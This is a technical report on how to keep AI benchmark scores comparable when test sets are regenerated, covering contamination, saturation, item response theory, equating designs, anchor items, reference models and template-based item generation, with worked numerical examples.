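# Keeping scores comparable when evaluation sets are regenerated for each model

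## Why test sets are regenerated and what that does to scores

An AI evaluation gives a model questions or tasks and reports the share it got right. For a long time, researchers published a fixed list of questions with scoring rules, called a benchmark, and ran each new model on it, so two scores on one benchmark referred to the same questions. Many evaluations now change the questions. Their maintainers replace questions every month, a program generates new ones for each run, people write questions designed to make a particular model fail, or another AI system composes the whole test. A difference between two scores can then come from the models, the questions or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

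Examination boards faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they cannot reuse last year's exam. Psychometrics, the statistics of testing, has methods for handling it, and this report uses some of its terms. An *item* is one scored question, task or scenario. A *set* is the collection of items given to a model on one occasion (psychometricians call it a form). The *generator* is whatever produces new items, whether a program, a template, a group of human writers, or an AI model together with its instructions.

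### Why testers replace items

The most common worry is that a model saw the test items during training, which researchers call contamination. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, where published benchmarks appear along with their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check on 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports in open-source software. An AI model had fifteen turns per task to get three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal details they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or specific wording from the problem text. For one task, Google's model did this when given only the identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set, saying that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks.

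It is harder to establish how much contamination inflates scores in general. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that models do far worse on programming-contest problems released after their training data ends. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that contamination is difficult to detect directly because a paraphrased item can raise a score and still escape a search for matching strings of words, and because developers seldom release the training data needed for such a search. However, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that most of the models it examined fell below its threshold for heavy contamination, and that the largest models tended to have much lower contamination scores, so memorization may not explain every high score.

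Testers who replace the items don't have to determine whether a model has already seen them, and replacement seems to help. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three leading models to reconstruct parts of multiple-choice items, such as the exact wording of a wrong option, that a model could hardly work out without having seen the item. The models succeeded substantially less often on newly generated items than on existing benchmarks. Keeping each problem and changing its details takes less work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes RV-Bench, which draws new random values for the variables in existing mathematics problems. Models showed a consistent gap between familiar and unseen versions.

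A test set can also stop being useful without any leak, because strong models come to answer nearly all of it correctly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and approach the highest level observed. They compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the expected measurement error on 60 language benchmarks. On 29 of them, the gap was small enough to count as high or very high saturation. Keeping the items private made no visible difference, but the evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, as expected (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. They recommend periodic refreshes, among other remedies.

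MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, has become less useful for comparing leading models. Several score above 90 on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though developers may also drop a benchmark for other reasons. This can happen quickly. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the successor to an earlier coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. After an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

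Other testers replace items to find out where one particular model fails. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built a platform on which people write items, in repeated rounds, that a chosen model gets wrong and another person gets right. Kiela and colleagues argue that for systems in critical settings, the worst case matters more than the average one. Safety testers also look for rare bad behaviour, and in *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) automate the search with an AI agent that invents scenarios to bring out a given behaviour.

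### Four kinds of regeneration

The methods differ in who or what writes the new items, and in how much of the old set survives.

| Kind | How new items arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | Maintainers retire some items at intervals and add others | LiveBench, in which White and colleagues replace about a sixth of the questions per update |
| Program or template | Code fills a fixed pattern with fresh values | RV-Bench, with new values for the variables in existing mathematics problems |
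| Humans writing against a model | People look for items that a chosen model fails | Dynabench, from Kiela and colleagues |
| AI composing items for each run | A model invents scenarios from a description and examples | Bloom, from Gupta and colleagues |

Real evaluations mix these. LiveBench, for instance, also contains logic puzzles that a program generates. The number of items that versions share matters more for comparing scores. Most items remain after a typical LiveBench update, but two runs of Bloom from the same configuration file can produce different scenarios, so two models may have no item in common.

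### Ability, difficulty and the logit

A percentage correct is an average over items, so it depends on which items are in the set. A plain average treats all items as interchangeable and equally hard, an assumption that Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, calls "almost never true". Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the consequence in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. If two models do equally well on easy items but differ on hard ones, their scores will be close on a set of mostly easy items and far apart on a set of mostly hard ones.

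To pull the two influences apart one needs a model of how they combine. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that estimate both together from item-by-item results. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

*Ability* is the model's position on a scale, and *difficulty* is the item's position on the same scale. The formula uses only the difference between them. The chance of success is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 27% when it is lower by 1.

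The unit of this scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 70% chance of success means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, whose logarithm is 0.85. So a model that succeeds 70% of the time on items of a single difficulty has an ability 0.85 logits above that difficulty. A gain of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale. The zero point is arbitrary because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

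A percentage score mixes a model's ability with the difficulty of the items. A score of 73% fits a model of ability 1 on items of difficulty 0 just as well as a model of ability 3 on items of difficulty 2, because the percentage determines only the difference between ability and difficulty. Measuring difficulty by the share of models that fail an item does not solve this, because, as Sun and colleagues point out, that share depends on how capable those models were. An item that half of a weak group fails is easier than one that half of a strong group fails.

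The same gain in ability also adds a different number of percentage points depending on the model's starting score. A one-logit gain takes a model from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%, which is why progress seems to stall on a saturated set. The increase also depends on how widely item difficulty varies. Suppose every item in one set has difficulty 0, while in another set half the items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. A model of ability 0 scores 50% on both sets, but a model of ability 1 scores 73% on the first and only 61% on the second.

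Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, reports that the Rasch model, a formula from human testing, and its close relatives fit AI benchmark data well. But a single number for ability is still a simplification. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They found that some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall level on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

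### An example: the spring set and the autumn set

Suppose a tester runs model A in spring and it scores 70%. By autumn the tester has regenerated the test set, and a newer model, B, scores 70% on the new one, so the two models appear to perform equally well.

The tester then runs A, unchanged, on the autumn set, and it scores 60%. A's ability is the same, so under the Rasch model, the drop comes from the items. We can treat the items within each set as equally difficult and set the spring set's difficulty to 0.

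1. A's 70% in spring corresponds to ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, so A's ability is 0.85.
2. A's 60% in autumn corresponds to ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, so A stands only 0.41 above the autumn set. The autumn set's difficulty is therefore 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44.
3. B's 70% in autumn puts it 0.85 above the autumn set, at 0.44 + 0.85 = 1.29.
4. On the spring set B would have succeeded with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.29)), about 78%.

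| | Spring set (difficulty 0) | Autumn set (difficulty 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 0.85) | 70% | 60% |
| Model B (ability 1.29) | 78%, projected | 70% |

B is better than A by 0.44 logits, which corresponds to ten percentage points on the autumn set and eight on the spring set. Adding the ten points A lost directly to B's autumn score, without using logarithms, gives a spring score of 80% instead of 78%. The error is small here, but the same shortcut would convert an autumn score of 95% to a spring score of 105%.

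This calculation assumes that all items in a set are equally difficult. Ho and colleagues similarly give each benchmark a single difficulty, though they add a slope for how widely its tasks vary. If the items vary in difficulty, a ten-point drop implies a larger shift in average difficulty, roughly 0.6 logits if both sets have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. The projected 78% would barely change, as long as the spread is similar in both sets. On a set of 100 items, A's 60% also has a standard error of about five percentage points, so in a real test some or all of the ten-point drop could be due to chance.

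### Four problems that follow

In the example, the difficulty changed unintentionally, but it can also change by design. When White and colleagues choose which LiveBench tasks to replace, they favour the oldest tasks and those that are easiest for current models, so the set tends to get harder as models improve. An unchanged model would then tend to lose points with each update.

Drift therefore makes score trends impossible to interpret. A chart of the newest model's score in each season would show 70% both times, even though ability rose by 0.44 logits. An easier autumn set could just as well have raised the score without any progress in ability. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, ability estimates from different periods are not directly comparable when the items change, unless someone equates them by adjusting for the difference between the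 sets.

Scores also depend on which model generates the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in four languages with relatively little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first on its own test. Part of this advantage came from biased grading, but when an independent automatic metric graded the translations, each model still ranked higher on its own texts than on its rivals', by a smaller margin. Xu and colleagues attribute this to style, because each model's texts resemble one another even across topics, and a model translates text in its own style better. Gupta and colleagues also found that changing the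 model that conducts the conversation in Bloom can shift the results substantially.

The last problem is unequal treatment of the models under test. If people write items until they have a hundred that model A fails, and then give those hundred to A and B, A's score will be close to zero by construction. B may pass many of them even if it is no more able than A, because nobody selected the items for B's mistakes. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge the risk that such data will align too closely with one target model, and they used two different target models in a later round to reduce it. The Rasch formula can't represent this effect because it gives each item a single difficulty for all models. Conversational tests also fit the formula poorly, because a model's early replies change what it faces next, so two models that start from the same scenario may end up with tasks of different difficulty.

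## Choosing how two sets will be connected

In the example of the spring and autumn sets, the tester used model A to connect the two and was partly lucky to still have access to it in autumn. Companies withdraw old models and items leak, so a tester who thinks about comparison only after finishing the second set may have no usable model or items left to connect it to the first. It is better to choose the connection before retiring the first set, based on the claims the scores will have to support.

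### Three kinds of claim

The least demanding claim is a ranking of the models available today. The tester can run all of them on the current set, so it doesn't matter whether last year's set was harder. The gap between two models only needs to be larger than chance would produce. How large that is depends on which questions the ranking is meant to cover. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second has a larger margin of error because it includes the luck of which questions the tester picked, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Testers who regenerate their sets need to estimate the second kind of accuracy, since they will replace this month's questions next month.

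A claim about change since last year requires knowing the difference in difficulty between the two sets. It also requires a unit, such as the logit, that means the same thing for weak and strong models.

The claim that a model has crossed a fixed threshold is the hardest to support. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model reaches 75% on the spring set. That score corresponds to an ability of 1.10 logits, which would earn only about 66% on the harder autumn set. Model B scored 70% in autumn, so it has crossed the threshold, but a tester who applied the 75% mark to the autumn set would report that it had not. The conversion between sets has to be accurate near the threshold, and errors elsewhere on the scale hardly matter.

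Exam boards have the same three concerns. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), licensing exams need close monitoring around the pass mark, admissions tests need it across the whole score range, and national surveys of schoolchildren focus on how the score distribution changes over time.

### Equating, linking and prediction

Linking means converting scores on one set into scores on another, and equating is its strictest form. Moses reserves the word "equating" for sets that testers build and administer in the same way, so the conversion only has to remove unintended differences in difficulty. After a successful equating, a converted score can replace a score on the other set for any purpose. Weaker links put scores on comparable scales, but the conversion may depend on the group of test takers used to calculate it.

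Prediction instead aims for the best guess of one model's score on the other set. Suppose models average 60% on each of two sets, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each and a correlation of 0.8 between the scores. A model that scores 80% on the first set is 20 points above average. The best prediction for the second set is 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76%, because part of an outstanding score is usually luck. Predicting back from 76% gives about 73%, not 80%. If a tester converted last year's scores by prediction, the best models' scores would move towards the average, and a chart would show a decline at the top that never happened. A link that matches the two sets' averages and spreads converts 80% to 80% in both directions.

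Moses lists six requirements for equating and describes them as aspirations that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly:

- Both sets measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying skill. A mathematics set that gains a section on reading charts may no longer qualify.
- Test takers work under the same conditions. In exams these include instructions, timing and permitted aids. For an AI model they would include the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and the grader.
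- The sets have equal and high reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers and not from luck.
- The conversion is symmetric, so that converting a score to the other set and back returns the original score. Prediction fails this test.
- The conversion is equitable: no test taker, at any level of ability, has a reason to prefer one set to the other.
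- The conversion is population invariant, so it comes out the same whichever group of test takers the tester used to calculate it.

The last requirement is a particular worry with AI models. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, warn that when two tests are not truly equatable, the link between them can change with the population. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models were unusually strong on one benchmark and weak on another, which is the sort of pattern that would cause this. A link between those two benchmarks based on Claude models would be wrong for other developers' models.

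### Lord's objection, and what remains

The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in 1980 that nobody can fully achieve equity. If one set has 100 items and another has 400, all equally hard, a model that answers 70% of such items correctly will average 70% on both. But with a pass mark of 75%, it will pass the short set about 16% of the time and the long one less than 2% of the time, because luck matters more on a short set. Its developer would therefore prefer the short set. Stretching the long set's scores around 70% would give this model the same spread on both, but it would also shift the averages of stronger and weaker models, so no single conversion achieves equity for every model.

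Lord concluded that strict equity is possible only if the two sets are so alike that nobody could tell them apart, in which case the scores need no adjustment. Brennan (2010), in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*, repeats the common summary that equating is "either impossible or unnecessary".

*Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* (van der Linden, 2019) identifies an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof. The theorem still holds, because it also follows from the fact that test scores come in whole steps. But after relaxing the problem slightly, van der Linden reached the opposite result, that two tests of the same ability can always be equated, whatever their reliability or length. In earlier work, van der Linden proposed pursuing equity by using a different conversion at each level of ability. Moses objects that such conversions probably break other requirements, since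 two test takers with identical answers could then receive different scores, which would be hard to defend on an AI leaderboard.

Weaker forms of equity are more useful in practice. First-order equity requires only that a test taker's average converted score on one set equal its average score on the other. Second-order equity also requires the same spread around that average. Brennan shows that a straight-line conversion of ordinary scores achieves first-order equity if the two sets are equally reliable. Curved conversions, including those based on item response theory, generally achieve neither exactly but usually come closer as reliability rises.

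The tester in the example can reasonably say that a model of B's ability would average about 78% on the spring set, but that doesn't make B's 70% in autumn as good as an actual 78% in spring for every purpose. The average is enough for a ranking or a trend, but the spread also matters for a threshold, as the pass-mark example shows. The simplest precaution is to keep the sets the same length, with the same mix of topics.

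### Every model takes every set

The most direct design is to give every model both sets, so that any difference between a model's two scores comes from the sets and from chance. This is difficult with people, because they get tired and learn from the first test. Exam researchers sometimes give half the group the tests in reverse order to measure these effects. A model that starts each item in a fresh session carries nothing over from earlier items. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that testers can also draw independent answers to the same question from a model, whereas people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts.

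The design assumes that testing conditions stay the same and that access to one set gives no model an advantage on the other. Computing is the main expense. Running 20 models on a new set every month takes 240 runs a year, and long agent tasks can make each run expensive. The design fails when a company withdraws a model or when a new model has trained on an old set.

That second problem arises only when the tester runs new models on the old set, since those models may well have learned its items. An old model cannot have learned items written after its training ended, so it is safer to run old models on the new set. Once two models both have scores on the new set, the tester can compare those scores directly, without converting them.

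### Random draws from one source

A tester who can't rerun old models can draw both sets at random from one large pool of items, or produce them with one unchanged generator. The sets then have the same expected difficulty and differ only by chance, and the tester can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. Moses describes an early example, in which the developers of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for US recruits in the First World War, assigned items to alternate forms at random to prevent cheating. They then checked the difficulty of each form and treated scores on the forms they kept as interchangeable, without adjustment.

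Exam boards also randomise the people, by handing out two forms alternately so that the groups taking them are about equally able. This works with thousands of students, but there are too few AI models for it, and a tester usually wants to compare two particular models rather than two groups. AI testers therefore have to randomise the items instead.

This takes little work because it requires no reruns and no secret store of old items, although an undrawn pool must stay secret. The sets have to be larger for the same precision. The method usually fails because the source changes. If the tester upgrades the AI model that writes the items, edits its instructions or hires new writers, the next set comes from a different population. Selective replacement, such as LiveBench's preference for retiring easy tasks, also breaks the assumption, because the remaining items are not a random draw.

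Related items are a less obvious problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. It tripled when the calculation allowed for questions on the same passage tending to be easy or hard together. Items from a single template could be related in the same way, so 500 items from 20 templates may give a much less precise score than 500 unrelated items.

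### Shared items

The third design puts some of the same items, called anchor items, in both sets. Different models can take the two sets, and their results on the anchor items show how much of the difference in scores is due to ability. This is the standard solution for exams taken by different groups of people, and the SAT, the US college admissions test, used it as early as 1941. A big advantage for AI is that the tester needs only the old model's recorded answers to each item, not the model itself.

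The anchor items have to keep the same difficulty and resemble the rest of the set. If every anchor item is an algebra problem and the sets also contain geometry, the link applies only to algebra. The tester can take anchor items from a larger pool with known difficulties instead of from the previous set. This is more flexible, but it depends on an item response model that fits the data.

Anchor items typically fail through contamination. If B's developer has trained B on the anchor items, B scores higher on them than its ability warrants. The link then overstates B's ability and makes the new items look harder than they are. Keeping the items secret helps. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports that NIST has begun testing models on datasets that their developers cannot see. But many leading models run only on their developers' servers,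 so each test sends the items to a company that could in principle keep them, and anchor items therefore need to be replaced periodically.

Having few models also makes it harder to connect two sets. In *IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial with simulated exam data, Briggs warns that links based on 10 anchor items and 500 students per test can be noisy, and AI testers rarely have 500 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that uncertainty about an item's parameters, such as its difficulty, falls with the square root of the number of models tested, so halving it takes four times as many models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks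 sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item statistics when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common with AI, where abilities often cluster because developers release models in families. A tester with a dozen models should probably rely on the average difficulty of many anchor items rather than on precise estimates for each.

### Shared models

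The tester can link two sets without shared items by running a few reference models on both. The change in their scores shows the change in difficulty. All the items can be new, which removes the risk that a leaked anchor item distorts the link. Human testing has no good equivalent across years, because students who return after a year have learned something, while a frozen reference model stays the same. With three reference models and a new set each month, the tester needs 36 runs a year plus one for each new model.

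The design assumes that the reference model stays the same. Companies can change a model without renaming it, or switch it off. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), based on 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 safety questions, shows that patterns in the answers can sometimes reveal such a change. Open-weight models are more dependable references because anyone can download and store them. But they tend to be weaker than the best closed models, and a reference model that fails nearly every item on a hard new set gives little information about how hard the set is.

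The other assumption is that difficulty changes by the same amount for the reference models as for the models of interest. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tested whether moving to another test shifts every model equally or also stretches the gaps between them. It used seven models with results on both versions of a test of how long a task AI can complete, from the evaluation organisation METR, and six with results on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. With so few models, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it was around 25%. Detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

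The answer also depended on the scale. In logits, gaps between models on MMLU carried over to MMLU-Pro almost unchanged, but in percentage points they grew by 31%. Costa recommends planning the panel in advance and choosing models from several families and across the whole previous range of scores. That seems right, since testers can learn little from seven similar models about how well a link works for stronger or weaker ones. The available models are never a random sample, but a tester can at least choose them from more than one developer.

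### How precise each design is

Miller gives the standard error of one score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. For a model that scores about 70% on a set of 500 unrelated items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2.0 percentage points.

If two models take independent sets drawn at random from the same source, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.05²), about 2.9 points. If they take the same set, part of the luck cancels out, because a set that happens to be easy helps both. The formula becomes

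SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. With r = 0.5 the answer is about 2.0 points. To do as well with independent sets, the tester would need 1,000 items in each.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many evaluations, the variance of the difference between two models' results is about equal to the variance of a single model's results. A correlation of 0.5 implies this equality when the two models have similar scores.

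The same formula applies when two models never took the same set but a reference model took both. The tester adds B's lead over the reference model on the new set to the reference model's lead over the older model on the old set. Each lead has a standard error of 2.0 points, and their sum has a standard error of 2.9. With five reference models instead of one, and the same correlation between all pairs, this falls to about 2.2. If the sets are instead connected by 50 shared items and only one model took each set, only those items provide evidence about the difference between the models. The standard error of that difference is 6.5 points. Results from more models on each set would reduce it by showing how hard the other items are relative to the shared ones.

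| Comparison of two models | Standard error | Difference needed at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| Same 500 items | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Independent random sets of 500 | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Different sets of 500, one shared reference model | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Different sets, only 50 shared items to go on | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

Models can answer the same item many times without tiring, and averaging those answers can improve these figures. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, Wang estimates that a model scoring about 50% must lead by 8 points for a significant result on a common set, but only by 2 to 4 points if the tester averages many answers to each item. Without item-by-item pairing, the required lead falls less, from 11 points to 8, because averaging doesn't reduce the chance variation in which items the tester drew.

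The 2.9 points for independent sets include only random differences in difficulty, so a precise comparison can still be wrong if the sets are not really random draws. If a new generator makes the autumn set ten points harder, the comparison is wrong by ten points, and adding items only makes the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Running a single reference model gives the same 2.9 points and would also reveal the change, so it is worth doing even when the sets are supposed to be random draws.

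### Matching the design to the claim

The designs work well together. A tester who keeps 50 secret items and also reruns three old models has two estimates of the same change in difficulty, and a large disagreement between them is a sign that at least one may be wrong. If nothing connects the sets, the tester can either use a scoring method that makes stronger assumptions about the items or start a new series. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that maintainers who want continuity after a revision run the same systems under both versions, and that they otherwise treat the versions as separate.

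| Claim | Constraints | Design | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking today | All models can take one set | Every model takes the same set | Compare results item by item |
| Ranking today | Each model needs fresh items | Random draws from one source | Freeze the generator and double the number of items |
| Change since last year | The old model still runs | Run the old model on the new set | Keep the prompt, tools and budget the same |
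| Change since last year | The old model is gone, but others from the old set still run | Shared models | Choose several families and a wide range of ability |
| Change since last year | No old model runs, but item results survive | Shared items | Keep the items secret and representative |
| Crossing a fixed threshold | Some items are secret and some old models still run | Shared items and shared models together | Use models near the threshold and sets of equal length and content |
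| Any claim across sets | No shared items or models, and the source has changed | None of the four | Start a new series, or state the extra assumptions |

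## Generating sets of equal difficulty from templates

Two sets of items drawn at random from one source have the same expected difficulty only if the source stays the same. A computer program is the easiest source to keep unchanged, because the tester can store the code and run it again years later. This is much harder to guarantee with an AI model that invents scenarios. Generating items with a program is called procedural generation, and it usually works by filling in templates.

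### How a template produces items

A template is the text of an item with blanks in place of some names and numbers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, built 100 templates from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The writer takes a problem and marks the parts that can change, such as a person's name or a price.
2. For each blank, the writer lists the permitted words or sets a range of numbers.
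3. The writer adds conditions that rule out nonsense, for example that a division must give a whole number.
4. The writer states the answer as a formula, so that the program can compute it for any values.
5. The program draws values at random, throws away draws that break a condition, and prints the question with its answer.

The random draws start from a number called the seed. The same program with the same seed always produces the same items, and a new seed produces a new set.

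A mistake in a template appears in every item it produces, so Mirzadeh and colleagues checked theirs in several ways. Software confirmed that the original numbers met the template's conditions and gave the original answer. People read ten instances of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two of the tested models got right.

These checks catch wrong answers, but they don't make the instances equally hard. Take an invented template:

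> {Name} packs {a} boxes with {b} pencils each, gives away {c} pencils and shares the rest equally among {d} classes. How many pencils does each class get?

The answer is (a × b − c) / d, and the condition is that it must be a whole number above zero. Two seeds might give these instances:

| | a | b | c | d | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 4 | 10 | 10 | 3 | (40 − 10) / 3 | 10 |
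| Second seed | 47 | 68 | 388 | 9 | (3,196 − 388) / 9 | 312 |

Both problems need the same three operations in the same order, but the second leaves far more room for mistakes. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) reports that two small models became less accurate on plain addition problems as the numbers got longer and the sums needed more carrying.

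Ivanova and colleagues also looked at the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full. The original problem had 62 toys, but the template drew totals between 100 and 500, so it could never reproduce that problem. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that with smaller, more natural numbers, Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 86.6% of the time instead of 82.1%, and Llama-3-8B 99.0% instead of 98.2%. The larger numbers therefore lowered Llama's estimated accuracy by fewer percentage points than Phi's, but by more in logits (about 0.6 against 0.3).

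### What happens across many sets

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran 25 models on 50 sets, each with one instance of every template. Gemma2-9B's highest and lowest scores across the sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by around 15. They took this as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data and do not really reason.

Ivanova and colleagues replied that scores on sets of 100 items vary about this much by chance. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%. If the items are unrelated, that average implies a standard deviation of 3.8 points per set, and the highest score among 50 such sets would typically be about 17 points above the lowest. The actual gap was slightly smaller, probably because every set used the same 100 templates.

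Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that most models did better on the original problems than on the generated ones, and suggested contamination as one explanation. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that treats instances of one template as related, and found a significant change in only eight. The generated problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

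A drop that isn't significant can still be real, especially with only 100 templates. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated the templates into other languages. Across 15 languages, the models they tested scored 3.1 points lower on generated problems than on the originals. In English the drop was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.0. It seems safest to assume that generated problems are a little harder than the originals, and not to compare a score on one with a published score on the other. Two sets generated from the same templates avoid this problem because the shift affects both.

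Larger sets give steadier scores. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how models reason about preferences, used three seeds to generate three sets of 1,440 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 91.7% to 93.2%, about as much variation as chance would produce, and the three models ranked in the same order on every set. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning with rules that have exceptions, compared 20 seeds and found no significant differences between them for any model.

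The variation in scores across seeds depends on what the seed controls. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one model with different seeds, but all three runs used the same items. It warns that such runs miss the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of items. Changing the generator's seed varies the items, but still leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of templates.

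### Changing the wording instead of the numbers

A tester could avoid the arithmetic problem by keeping the numbers and rewriting the text. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a tool called BenchDrift to measure how this affects scores. One AI model rewords each problem, a second discards rewordings that no longer have the original answer, and a third grades the replies. The rewordings change the style, names, tone or layout. Thakur and colleagues took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, kept an average of about 20 rewordings per problem, and tested eight open-weight models.

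On average, 45.9% of problems went from right to wrong under at least one rewording, and 28.8% went from wrong to right. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the original GSM8K problems, but only 38.2% of them under every wording. It solved 99.2% under at least one wording.

These figures are of little use for predicting a model's score on a fresh set. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each wording of a problem would fail at least one of 20 wordings 99% of the time, but its average would still be 80%. The rates for single kinds of rewording are more useful for comparing sets. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of right answers wrong, while adding blank space did so for 11.7%. Recasting the problem as a programming task turned 41.2% of right answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. At those rates, a model that scored 80% on the original wording would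 lose 33 points and gain 4, and finish at about 51%.

Two sets with the same problems can therefore differ greatly in difficulty if one has more of the damaging rewordings. Mostly the same rewordings were damaging for each model (the average rank correlation between two models was 0.77), so a tester can give each set the same mix of more and less damaging ones.

Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with other AI models as the rewriter, validator and judge. The ranking of models by fragility barely changed in any version, and they conclude that no single role dominates. Changing only the rewriter lowered the average right-to-wrong rate from 36.2% to 34.5%, but changing the validator and judge while keeping the same rewriter lowered it from 45.9% to 36.2%. A tester who keeps the rewriter fixed should therefore keep the validator and judge fixed too.

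They did not compare the validator or the judge with human readers. In one of their examples, Phi-4's answer to a reworded problem was that there was not enough information to solve it. That answer would be correct if the rewriter had dropped a measurement, and only another language model checked for this.

### Calibrating families instead of items

Exam developers have used programs to generate items for decades. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews this work, which divides the features of an item that can vary into *radicals*, which change its difficulty, and *incidentals*, which don't. Items that differ only in incidentals are called clones. In the pencil template, the person's name is presumably incidental, but the numbers are radicals, so the two instances above are not clones.

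Estimating the difficulty of every instance would defeat the purpose, since a tester may use each one only once. The alternative is to calibrate the family, meaning all the items that one template can produce. Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, proposed a model in which each family has its own distribution of item parameters. In Rasch terms:

difficulty of an instance = family average + deviation of that instance

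The tester runs a sample of instances on a reference panel to estimate the family's average difficulty and how far instances typically deviate from it. New instances then need no calibration of their own.

The deviations matter even when they average to zero, because the spread of difficulty also affects the score. If a family has an average difficulty of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 logit, a model with an ability of 1 will solve about 70% of its instances. A tester who ignored the spread would expect 73% and slightly underestimate the model's ability. According to Sommer and Arendasy, simulations show that using family values instead of item values causes only a small bias, which a few extra items can offset. This holds if the instances in a family are similar enough, and in practice they sometimes aren't.

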